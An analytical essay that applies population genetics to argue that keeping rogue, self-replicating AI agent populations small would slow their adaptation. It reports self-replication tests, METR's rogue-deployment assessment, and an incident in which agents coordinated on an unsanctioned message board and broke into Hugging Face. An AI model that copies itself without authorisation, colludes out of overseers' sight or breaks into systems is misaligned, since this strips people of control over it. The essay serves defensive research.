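# Keeping rogue AI populations small to slow their adaptation

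## The strategy and the rogue AI populations it is aimed at

A rogue AI population is all the running copies of AI agents that operate and copy themselves without human authorisation. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, use accounts and write files. Nobody has yet reported such a population surviving on its own in the wild, although agents have copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratory tests, and agents in a company's evaluation have broken into another company's systems. If a population did get loose, its copies would come to differ from one another. Those that were hardest to find and remove would leave the most descendants, and in time they would make up most of the population. Biologists call this adaptation by natural selection, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

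One way to slow that process is to keep the population small. Defenders would reduce the number of running copies through takedowns, in which hosts, companies or authorities remove copies, and compute denial, which restricts the processors, accounts and money that copies need to run. This could help even if some copies always survived. A smaller population has fewer chances to produce a useful new trait, and a trait that only one or two copies carry can vanish by accident before it spreads, for example when a host wipes the machine for an unrelated reason. Useful traits would then appear rarely, and defenders could use the time between them to find the latest improvement and respond to it. Suppose, for illustration, that one new copy in a million carries a useful change. A population that makes a million new copies per generation would produce about one such copy every generation, while a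 population that makes a thousand would produce about one every thousand generations.

The reasoning comes from population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited traits spread, and biologists have tested it on organisms. It may apply poorly to AI. An agent can search for improvements instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. Each takedown also spares the copies best able to survive the next one, and a population reduced to a few copies can grow back from a source the defenders never reached.

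### What would make such a population evolve

Natural selection requires only that something copies itself, that the copies inherit differences, and that those differences affect how many further copies each one leaves. The copies don't need to be alive or have intelligence or intentions. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* notes that anything meeting these conditions is open to Darwinian evolution, including computers if they ever learned to copy themselves without human help and kept getting better at it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of Tierra, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations without human direction, Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites.

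An invented case shows how this could work with AI agents. Several copies of an agent run on rented servers, and each sometimes starts another copy and gives it a file of working notes. One copy has added a line to its notes about renewing the rental a week early. Copies without the line sometimes shut down when a payment fails, while copies with it keep running and making more copies. Some months later, most of the running copies have the line, whether or not any of them understood why it mattered.

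The note counts because the next copy receives it. A copy that does well only because it runs on a fast machine does not pass that advantage on, so selection cannot act on it. A variant is a copy that differs from its parent in something its own copies inherit, and a lineage is a copy together with all its descendants. A beneficial variant is one whose lineage grows faster than the rest under present conditions. An AI agent's copies could inherit its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves), but also much else. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour. It also lists the ways these could change: an agent might rewrite them, fine-tune a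 model by further training, merge two models or build a new tool.

A computer normally copies model weights exactly, so differences between copies of an AI would come more from the changes each agent makes to its own notes and code than from copying errors, as they do with DNA. Notes can also pass on what an agent has learned, which genes ordinarily do not. Anthropic has tried a small version of this, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill. Its researchers had successive instances of a small model set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each instance inherited notes on what the previous one had tried and where it had failed.

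### Agents that run without permission

A rogue AI population has to both operate without authorisation and copy itself. So far, the evidence for these two abilities comes from separate sources.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model, which treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that does not hold up a release.

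METR has since studied a nearer possibility, that agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their plausible robustness to rise substantially within months. A rogue deployment could run entirely on the company's own machines without copying itself, so the finding concerns how a rogue AI population might begin and gives no estimate of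 how large one could grow. METR acknowledged as a weakness of the pilot that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information.

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, came a few months later. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard test of hacking ability (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, each from its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. About 700 of them joined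 the attack on Hugging Face.

These agents did things that a rogue AI population would also have to do. They worked together without permission, reached systems they had no right to enter, and passed on what they had learned. Axios reports that as the computing budget of the agent that created the board ran down, it handed its accumulated work to a new successor with more budget. But OpenAI had launched the agents for its own test, and nothing in the incident amounts to a population that found its own computing power and ran on it. Similarly, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written in October, Oliver Sourbut (2026) counted breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things that had already happened, and full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near.

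### Agents that copy themselves

Air and colleagues at the security research group Palisade Research ran the fullest public tests of copying. They gave an agent a single prompt to take over a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a complete working copy of a model there, including the weights, the software that runs them and the program through which the model acts. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table excludes runs where the model refused the task.

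| Model | Runs without a refusal | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 (13%) |
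| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models in these rows each installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone may download, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach. The Qwen models copied their own weights. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12, or about 15 per cent of all runs.

A population's growth depends on whether its copies can make further copies. In one trial, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, gave it one prompt and left it alone. It set up a copy in the United States, which set up one in Finland, which set up one in India, all within 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the trial while the last copy was still working. Each copy in this chain left one successor, which shows that copying can continue but not that numbers would grow. For numbers to grow, the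 average copy has to leave more than one lasting copy before somebody removes it. In the third link of a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, only 6 per cent of runs without a refusal ended in a working copy, or about one in 17.

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from the measured copying times and success rates. With Opus, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Starting from one copy, that is a doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call the figure an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, the test machines had weak defences, and the prompt named the machine to attack. A real agent would have to find machines with processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such machines that are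 also reachable and poorly protected. Compute denial works by lowering the carrying capacity, written K, which is the largest population that the available computing power can support. A simulation with unlimited targets has no K, so it can estimate how fast a population might grow at the start but not the size at which it would stop growing.

In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could replicate on cheap hardware outside data centres. Models with under 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could carry out many of the separate steps on poorly secured household devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence, as Gupta (2026) reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*. Banyan Hill describes two of the tests. In one, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android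 TV boxes costing about 55 dollars each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, which is about 43 minutes per thousand tokens. In the other, on a simplified network of eight virtual devices, a larger model called GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, not a copy of itself, on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. Anthropic estimated that small models would complete the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

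Anthropic says growth in a population like that would be "slow (with a doubling time of days)", as quoted by Tom's Guide in *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. If the population doubled every two days, it would need almost four weeks to reach the 13,000 copies that Palisade's simulator reaches in half a day. Defenders working by hand might keep up with that growth if they could find the copies. Geo News reported in *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's warning, while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider and its likelihood unknown.

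These tests all measure whether agents can copy themselves. The evidence on whether they would do so unasked is patchier. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had the access and came under operational pressure. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A person could also release such an agent on purpose, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered criminals with AI agents the bigger concern. That changes the problem for a defender, because a criminal who keeps improving the agent adds new variants to the population however few copies are running.

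### Domesticated or feral

In 2026, it was openly disputed whether AI was anywhere near evolving by itself. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on what they called evolvable AI. In their breeder scenario, humans decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody decides, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. They argued that current methods were gradually moving from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem scenario. They also saw a danger in breeding itself, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, and a more able system is harder to control. People have bred animals for traits such as milk and coat colour, which do not affect whether humans stay in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute,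 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations.

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) had already argued that AI is domesticated, and that it would pose a grave danger only if it went feral and reproduced without supervision. Boudry answered the three in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a commentary in PNAS. One of their main examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry pointed out that the agents reproduce only if they do well on benchmarks that humans chose, which makes it a breeding programme. Müller and colleagues had anticipated this kind of argument, replying that freely downloadable models have no single breeder, since users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what survives. Boudry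 responded that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this isn't blind selection. On cognitive ability, he cited chess programs, which developers have improved for decades without making them any harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents in question can run commands and rent servers.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues partly from precaution that, with stakes this high, nobody should wait for certainty. It also argues that as systems grow more complex, developers acting as breeders can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and a rare catastrophic failure may never show up in a test. As evidence that the threat is near, it cites Palisade's results, conceding that the copying there was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but arguing that it opens the way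 to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry has the stronger case about the present. Palisade's agents copied themselves because a prompt told them to, on machines that the researchers had prepared, and no one has yet shown free-running agents in which some lineages outgrow others. But he grants that AI will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or through malice.

The strategy of keeping numbers small applies only from that point on. Both sides accept that imperfect control selects for copies that escape it, and Boudry thinks a feral population would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. He expects a drive for self-preservation to take thousands of generations of blind selection or more to evolve, unless somebody programs it in. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms because it can improve by design. Keeping the population small would therefore delay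 adaptation a great deal if Boudry is right, but perhaps very little if Müller and colleagues are.

No one who has argued about evolving AI proposes keeping rogue populations small to slow their adaptation. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh want regulators to test whether a system could become a lineage, and to forbid it to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects that domesticated AI will have to hunt down any feral ones. Anthropic comes closest. It advises hardening systems against replicators and says to "also prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", but its concern there is how far they spread. The idea that a smaller population would also adapt more slowly is an inference from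 population genetics.

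## Why small populations adapt slowly

How fast a population adapts depends on three quantities from population genetics. The population size, N, is the number of copies running at a given time. The beneficial mutation rate, U, is the chance that a new copy is a beneficial variant, meaning one that improves on its parent. The selective advantage, s, is how much faster a beneficial variant grows per generation than the rest, so s = 0.1 means 10 per cent faster. Nobody has measured U or s for AI agents, so the running example below assumes that U = 0.00001, or one new copy in 100,000, and that s = 0.1.

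A generation is the time it takes for successors to replace the running copies. Suppose the population has filled its carrying capacity, so that the average copy leaves one lasting successor and the population size N stays constant. Then N new copies start in each generation. If each has a probability U of being a beneficial variant, the average number of beneficial variants per generation is N × U, called the mutation supply.

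### Why most useful changes disappear

Most of these variants die out before they make any difference. The copy that added a line to its notes about renewing its server rental early has s = 0.1, so it leaves 1.1 lasting successors on average. If successors come at random, it has a 33 per cent chance of leaving none, 37 per cent of leaving one, 20 per cent of leaving two and 10 per cent of leaving more. An ordinary copy leaves none about 37 per cent of the time, and *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for a new variant with a very small advantage. The useful line therefore lowers the risk of immediate loss only from 37 to 33 per cent, and each of the copy's successors then runs the same 33 per cent risk.

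A short argument gives the chance that the lineage survives all this. It starts from an observation that the geneticist Ronald Fisher made in 1922, which *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts: while a variant is rare, one can study its carriers separately from the rest of the population. Call the chance of survival p. The lineage dies out only if none of the first copy's successors founds a surviving lineage. The copy has 1 + s successors on average, and each succeeds with chance p, so the average number that succeed is (1 + s)p. For random numbers of this kind, the chance of getting zero is e raised to the power −(1 + s)p, which gives

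1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s and p are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. Cancelling terms leaves sp = p²/2, so p = 2s, a result J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. A variant 10 per cent better than the rest has roughly a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and one 1 per cent better has a 2 per cent chance. The rule slightly overestimates the chance of survival for strong variants. Solving the full equation for s = 0.1 gives 17.6 per cent, and in the computer simulations of *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, the chance of survival was close to 2s when s was small but departed from it as s grew.

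A variant is established once it has enough copies that chance alone is unlikely to remove it. Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, put that point at about 1/s copies, which is ten in the running example.

Haldane's rule also assumes that chance spreads successors fairly evenly among copies. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, which divides 2s by the variance in the number of successors per copy. That variance is about 1 in the random case above, but it could be far higher for rogue agents, because a single copy that broke into a large computing cluster might start hundreds of others while most copies started none. If the variance were 10, a variant with s = 0.1 would establish only about 2 per cent of the time. Biologists describe such a population by its effective population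 size, which is the size of a constant population in which chance would change variant frequencies as much as in the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals.

Biologists have seen this kind of loss in bacteria. Alexander and MacLean (2020), in *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, put an average of three cells or fewer of a streptomycin-resistant strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* into each of hundreds of small cultures and counted how many cultures grew. At one-sixteenth of the dose that stops a large population of this strain, a single cell founded a growing population 55 to 73 per cent as often as it did without the drug. At one-eighth, it did so only 3 to 5 per cent as often. Resistant cells can have an advantage over sensitive ones at doses this low, but the drug still harmed them, raising the share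 of dead cells from 3 or 4 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Each cell's chance of founding a population did not depend on how many others were present, so larger groups were more likely to grow only because they had more cells that could each succeed. Saebelfeld, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance*, found that low doses could also prevent single resistant *E. coli* cells from founding populations.

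If rogue AI copies behaved like these cells, a measure that removed only some of the better-adapted copies could still wipe out most new variants while they were rare, but it would fail against a variant that was already common.

### The wait and the sweep

In a population of N members that each produce beneficial variants at rate U per generation, NU such variants arise per generation. A variant with selective advantage s has a probability of about 2s of establishing, so the average wait for the next one that establishes is about 1/(2NUs) generations.

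A beneficial variant then has to spread until nearly all copies descend from it, which is called a sweep. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a fraction s each generation, so the variant takes about (ln N)/s generations to grow from one copy to half the population, where ln is the natural logarithm. The non-carriers take equally long to shrink from half the population to the last one, so a full sweep takes about (2/s) ln N generations. Because of the logarithm, sweeps take a similar time in large and small populations, whereas the wait for a beneficial variant is inversely proportional to population size.

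| Copies running (N) | Beneficial variants per generation (NU) | Average wait for one that establishes | Length of a sweep | Others establishing during one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 generations | 230 generations | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 generations | 138 generations | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 5,000 generations | 92 generations | 0.02 |

The last column is the sweep length divided by the wait, which is 4NU ln N. When this ratio is well below 1, each variant usually finishes spreading before the next one establishes, so the population adapts one step at a time. This is the mutation-limited regime. The population of 100 is well inside it, the population of 1,000 is near its edge, and the population of 100,000 is far outside it.

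The condition does not depend on the advantage s, because a variant with twice the advantage establishes twice as often but also sweeps in half the time. Defenders who want to push a population below the threshold would therefore need to know U, the fraction of new copies that are improvements, but not how useful the next improvement will be. With U = 0.00001, the number reaches 1 at about 3,100 copies. With U = 0.001, it reaches 1 at about 60 copies, and agents that choose their changes because they expect them to help might well improve that often.

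Within the regime, the speed of adaptation still depends on s. Steps arrive at a rate of 2NUs and each adds s to the population's growth advantage, so the advantage rises by 2NUs² per generation. Doubling s makes adaptation four times as fast.

Desai and Fisher use slightly different constants. In their model a variant establishes with chance s, so the wait is 1/(NUs). They time the sweep from establishment until the variant makes up a large fraction of the population, which takes about (1/s) ln(Ns) generations. Full replacement takes about twice as long. Their condition is that NU should be well below 1/ln(Ns). In the running example, this raises the threshold from about 3,100 copies to about 14,000, and s has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. They point out that the chance of establishing is 2s in the standard textbook model and about 2.8s for cells that divide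 in two, and that no model is correct for every real population. Even if someone had measured U for a rogue AI population, the formulas could at best give the threshold to within a factor of several.

These times are in generations, so faster copying shortens them. If a generation lasts an hour, close to the doubling time that Palisade's simulator projected under ideal conditions, 500 generations take three weeks and 5,000 take seven months. If a generation lasts two days, in line with Anthropic's expectation that numbers would double in days, 500 generations take 2.7 years and 5,000 take 27 years. How defenders limit the population also matters. If they constantly remove copies and the survivors quickly replace them, a population of 1,000 might turn over every few hours, and every replacement is another chance for a useful change. If a shortage of computing power holds the population at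 1,000 and each copy runs for weeks, far fewer new copies start each day.

The waits are also only averages. If the average wait is 500 generations, there is about a 10 per cent chance that a useful variant establishes within the first 50, and a 37 per cent chance that none does within 500. A defender who planned around the average would sometimes have a tenth of the expected time or less.

Below a certain size, shrinking the population further no longer slows adaptation much. When N is much smaller than 1/s, luck outweighs a variant's advantage, and any new variant, useful or not, has about a 1/N chance of taking over, as Joshi and colleagues explain. Halving the population then halves the number of beneficial variants it produces but doubles each one's chance of taking over. In the running example, the wait levels off at 1/U, or 100,000 generations, and is already about 70,000 for a population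 of five. A population that small is more likely to die out than to adapt, and that would be the better reason for cutting it further.

### Why extra copies add little to a large population

In the population of 100,000, a new variant establishes every five generations but would need 230 generations to take over, so dozens are spreading at once. If copies inherit only from their parents, two improvements in separate lineages cannot both take over. One lineage might renew its rentals early while another hides its network traffic, and one would have to displace the other. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference* explains that it strengthens with population size and mutation rate, because more beneficial variants then coexist.

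Desai and Fisher describe a second effect. While one improvement is still spreading, another can arise in the same lineage, and copies with both outgrow copies with only one. Later copies then descend almost entirely from the few that already carry the most improvements. A useful change that arises in any other copy is almost always lost, because that copy's lineage is dying out. Most added copies fall outside the leading group, so their useful changes are usually lost too.

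The 2s rule fails here too. In *The population genetics of collateral resistance and sensitivity*, variants with small benefits have almost no chance of surviving competition. Most adaptation comes from variants whose benefit exceeds a cut-off that depends on N and U.

As a result, Desai and Fisher find that the speed of adaptation in a large population grows only with the logarithm of its size. Their approximate formula for the speed is 2s² ln(Ns) divided by the square of ln(s/U). In the running example, a population of 10 million would gain a 10 per cent improvement roughly every 31 generations, and a population of 100,000 roughly every 46. Removing 99 per cent of the copies would therefore slow adaptation by only about a third. Removing 99 per cent of the remainder, leaving 1,000 copies, would make adaptation about eleven times slower, with one improvement every 500 generations. Below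 the threshold, each further tenfold cut gives about a tenfold delay, until the population is down to a few dozen copies.

Reducing a very large population to a large one would not slow its adaptation much, though it could still be worth doing to limit the harm the copies do.

AI agents might escape some of this competition. Fisher and the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed in the early 1930s that sex is useful because it combines improvements from different lineages in one individual. Agents could do the same by exchanging notes or code, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages on a shared board. Large populations would then waste fewer improvements, and adaptation would speed up more than logarithmically with population size. Improvements could also spread without new copies of an agent, which would shorten the sweep.

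Desai and Fisher's basic model also assumes that the population size stays constant, every beneficial variant has the same advantage, improvements add up without interfering with one another, and conditions do not change. A rogue population under attack would break most of these assumptions. In particular, its numbers would rise and fall, which would change how chance acts on rare variants.

Small populations adapt more slowly, but they can still end up better adapted. In *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, Handel and Rozen (2009) simulated bacteria in which some combinations of mutations were beneficial, but any single further mutation made the bacteria less fit. Large populations evolved along predictable paths and often got stuck at these combinations. Small populations evolved along more random paths and could reach better ones. Keeping a rogue population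 small could therefore slow its adaptation but, by chance, leave it better adapted eventually.

### HIV under better drugs

HIV treatment is the closest thing to a trial of this strategy. An infected person carries a large population of viruses that make frequent copying errors, and some errors make a virus resistant to a drug. Resistance arose quickly and predictably on the early drugs, but it arises slowly, if at all, on modern combinations. If better drugs work by making new resistant viruses rarer, resistance should also spread differently when it does appear. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*.

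The researchers looked at how genetically varied the viruses were after resistance spread. If resistance arises once and spreads, nearly all the viruses in the patient descend from a single ancestor and share its other mutations, so diversity is low. Biologists call this a hard sweep. If resistance arises many times in different viruses, their descendants spread together and the population stays varied, which is a soft sweep. Low diversity after resistance has spread is therefore a sign that resistant viruses were rare.

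Feder and colleagues used sequences from 6,717 patients, collected between 1989 and 2013, each of whom had taken only one drug regimen. Most records held just one sequence per patient, a blend of many viruses. Where the viruses differed, the laboratory often recorded an ambiguous letter, and Feder and colleagues counted these letters to estimate diversity. They checked the method against patients with many separate sequences, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Laboratories became more likely to record ambiguous letters over the years, which could have made the newer drugs look different for no biological reason, so they randomly discarded some of the letters from later years to make the periods comparable.

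Resistance was associated with a much larger loss of diversity on the more effective regimens. Among drugs that block the enzyme HIV uses to copy its genes, diversity fell by 13.6 per cent with each resistance mutation on the stronger combinations and by 4.3 per cent on the weaker ones. Among regimens that included a protease inhibitor, which blocks another viral enzyme, it fell by 30.3 per cent per mutation on the stronger form and by 4.3 per cent on the weaker. The researchers also compared regimens by the share of patients whose virus was still suppressed after about a year, which ranged from 5 per cent on a single early drug to 100 per cent on the best combination. For treatments that worked in 50 per cent of patients, viruses with three resistance mutations were about as diverse as viruses with none. For treatments that worked in 80 per cent, viruses with three mutations had 54 per cent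 fewer ambiguous letters than viruses with none.

This is good evidence that resistance arose many times on weak drugs and only occasionally on strong ones, which means better treatment cut the mutation supply, N times U. It is weaker evidence for keeping N small, because the data cannot show whether N or U fell. Feder and colleagues list several possibilities. Better drugs may shrink the replicating population faster or further, or shrink the reservoir of virus that drugs cannot reach. Patients may take them more reliably because they have fewer side effects. Resistance to the newer combinations may also require more mutations in the same virus, which lowers U without changing N. If that is the main reason, HIV treatment is better evidence for using several measures at once than for keeping numbers down.

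### How many viruses count

The HIV evidence also depends on the size of the virus population in a patient, which virologists have argued over since the 1990s. Counting infected cells gives about 10 million to 100 million, but a 1997 analysis of the virus's genetic diversity put the effective population size at about 1,000. In a population of 100 million, every possible single mutation would arise in every generation and resistance would be all but certain, while in a population of 1,000, resistance would depend mostly on luck.

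Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2014), in *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, estimated how often resistance arises. One common resistance mutation changes a single amino acid in the virus's copying enzyme, and either of two one-letter changes to the gene can produce it. If both versions appear in one patient, resistance must have arisen at least twice. Among 17 patients in whom this mutation alone took over, seven had both versions and ten had only one, and the virus had lost more genetic diversity in those ten. From these results, the researchers inferred that the mutation arose about once per generation. Dividing by the mutation rate gave an effective population size of about 150,000, far above the estimate based on diversity and far below the number of infected cells.

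Rouzine, Coffin and Weinberger (2014), in *Fifteen Years Later*, thought the method was sound but the estimate was probably too low. It was based on only about 5 per cent of the genome, so it could have missed some separate origins. The replicating population also falls about a hundredfold when treatment starts, so if the mutations arose during treatment, the population before it must have been much larger. A study of monkeys on the same drug implied more than a million replicating viruses. Pennings and colleagues had suggested that the effective size was low because only mutations in the fittest viruses persist, the same waste that Desai and Fisher describe. Rouzine and colleagues replied that this explanation doesn't fit drug resistance well. A resistance mutation gives an advantage of almost 100 per cent when the drug is present, while the fittest virus in an untreated patient is only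 about 10 per cent better than the average one, so it should matter little which virus the mutation occurs in.

Balagam, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *Taking Multiple Infections of Cells and Recombination into Account*, added more detail to their simulations of HIV and again found a small effective size. But much of the gap between low and high estimates comes from measuring different things. Diversity depends on the population's history, including recent sweeps that made its members more alike, whereas the number of times resistance arises depends on how many viruses are copying themselves now. Liu and Mittler (2008), in *Selection dramatically reduces effective population size in HIV-1 infection*, calculated that repeated sweeps with s = 0.1 would give a population of 10 million the diversity of one of about 28,000. *A spatio-temporal assessment of simian/human immunodeficiency virus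 (SHIV) evolution* compared the two measures in macaques carrying a hybrid of the monkey and human viruses. In three animals, resistance had arisen at least three or four times. Estimates of effective size from those repeated origins ranged from about 12,000 to 570,000, while diversity in the same animals suggested between 85 and 1,500.

The estimate from repeated origins is the relevant one for anyone trying to slow adaptation, but defenders could easily mistake low diversity among rogue AIs for a small population. If they seized copies from many hosts and found nearly identical notes and code, they might conclude that the population was small, when a recent sweep through a very large one would leave the same uniformity. Finding the same new trick in copies whose other notes differ would be a better warning, since it would suggest that the trick had arisen several times and that the population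 was producing improvements quickly. This evidence would still be ambiguous if agents passed tricks to one another.

Researchers cannot use HIV to estimate how small a rogue AI population would have to be to adapt slowly. They know HIV's mutation rate and which mutations confer resistance, and they have thousands of patients in whom the virus has evolved independently. For rogue agents, nobody knows the corresponding rate, U, and there are no comparable populations from which to estimate it. HIV also changes through copying errors, whereas an agent can search for helpful changes, so reducing the number of copies might not reduce improvements proportionately.

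## Whether AI lineages need large numbers to find improvements

The long waits in the running example rest on the assumptions that only one new copy in 100,000 is an improvement and that each improvement has to spread from a single copy through its descendants. Both fit most organisms reasonably well, since DNA copying errors occur whether or not they would help, and organisms mostly pass their genes only to their own offspring.

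AI agents could break both assumptions. An agent could read its own code, work out why copies keep failing and write a fix. This is directed variation, in which the agent chooses changes because it expects them to help. The agent could then send the fix to every other copy. It could also adopt improvements that people have made, such as a newer model, or keep learning for weeks without starting a new copy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Luc Steels calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" but gives no figure for it, though the formulas can give rough ones.

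### Changes made on purpose

Directed variation raises U, the rate at which useful variants arise. If one deliberate change in 100 helps, U is 0.01 instead of 0.00001. A population of N copies adapts one step at a time only while 4NU ln N is well below 1. With the higher U, that quantity reaches 1 at about 10 copies instead of about 3,100. In a population of 100, a useful variant would establish every five generations instead of every 5,000, and about 18 more would establish while one spread through the population.

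Cutting the population from 1,000 copies to 100 would also achieve less, because improvements would still compete with one another at 100 copies. The figure of 10 copies is rough, because in a population that small, luck matters about as much as a 10 per cent advantage.

Systems that use language models to improve computer programs give some idea of what U might be. A person supplies a starting program and code that scores any version of it. A language model proposes a change, and the system runs and scores the result. It saves the better versions for the model to build on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. Its predecessor, FunSearch, typically needed millions of language model samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

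Other systems have needed even fewer. Like AlphaEvolve, the system in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tried to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. It saved effort by rejecting near-duplicates of earlier proposals before running them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the self-rewriting agents that Boudry called a breeding programme. Each agent studied the logs of its own test results, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its code. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents had to recover twelve equations and could experiment on their own before submitting anything for scoring.

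| System | Task | Versions scored | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | More than 50 mathematical problems | Typically thousands of samples | Matched the best known answer on about 75%, beat it on about 20% | Novikov and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve | Packing 26 circles in a square | 150 | Beat AlphaEvolve's packing | Lange and colleagues |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixing real software problems (the SWE-bench test) | 80 | Rose from 20% to 50% of tasks solved | Zhang and colleagues |
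| AgenticEvolve | Twelve equations | 316 in all | Recovered eleven | *AgenticEvolve* |

The count for AgenticEvolve excludes the work its agents did before submitting, which took 4,939 requests to the language model. LLM-SR, an older method, scored all 12,000 of its samples.

These totals do not show how many of the changes helped. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication. It covers 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, in which a language model writes down lessons from earlier attempts to guide the next ones. The best program was typically six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests, so about one attempt in 20 was useful. Most of the others were dead ends. The rate was probably lower in AlphaEvolve's best-known result,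 a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. That result took 15 successive changes. If the search used thousands of samples, as AlphaEvolve's searches typically do, fewer than one in 100 contributed.

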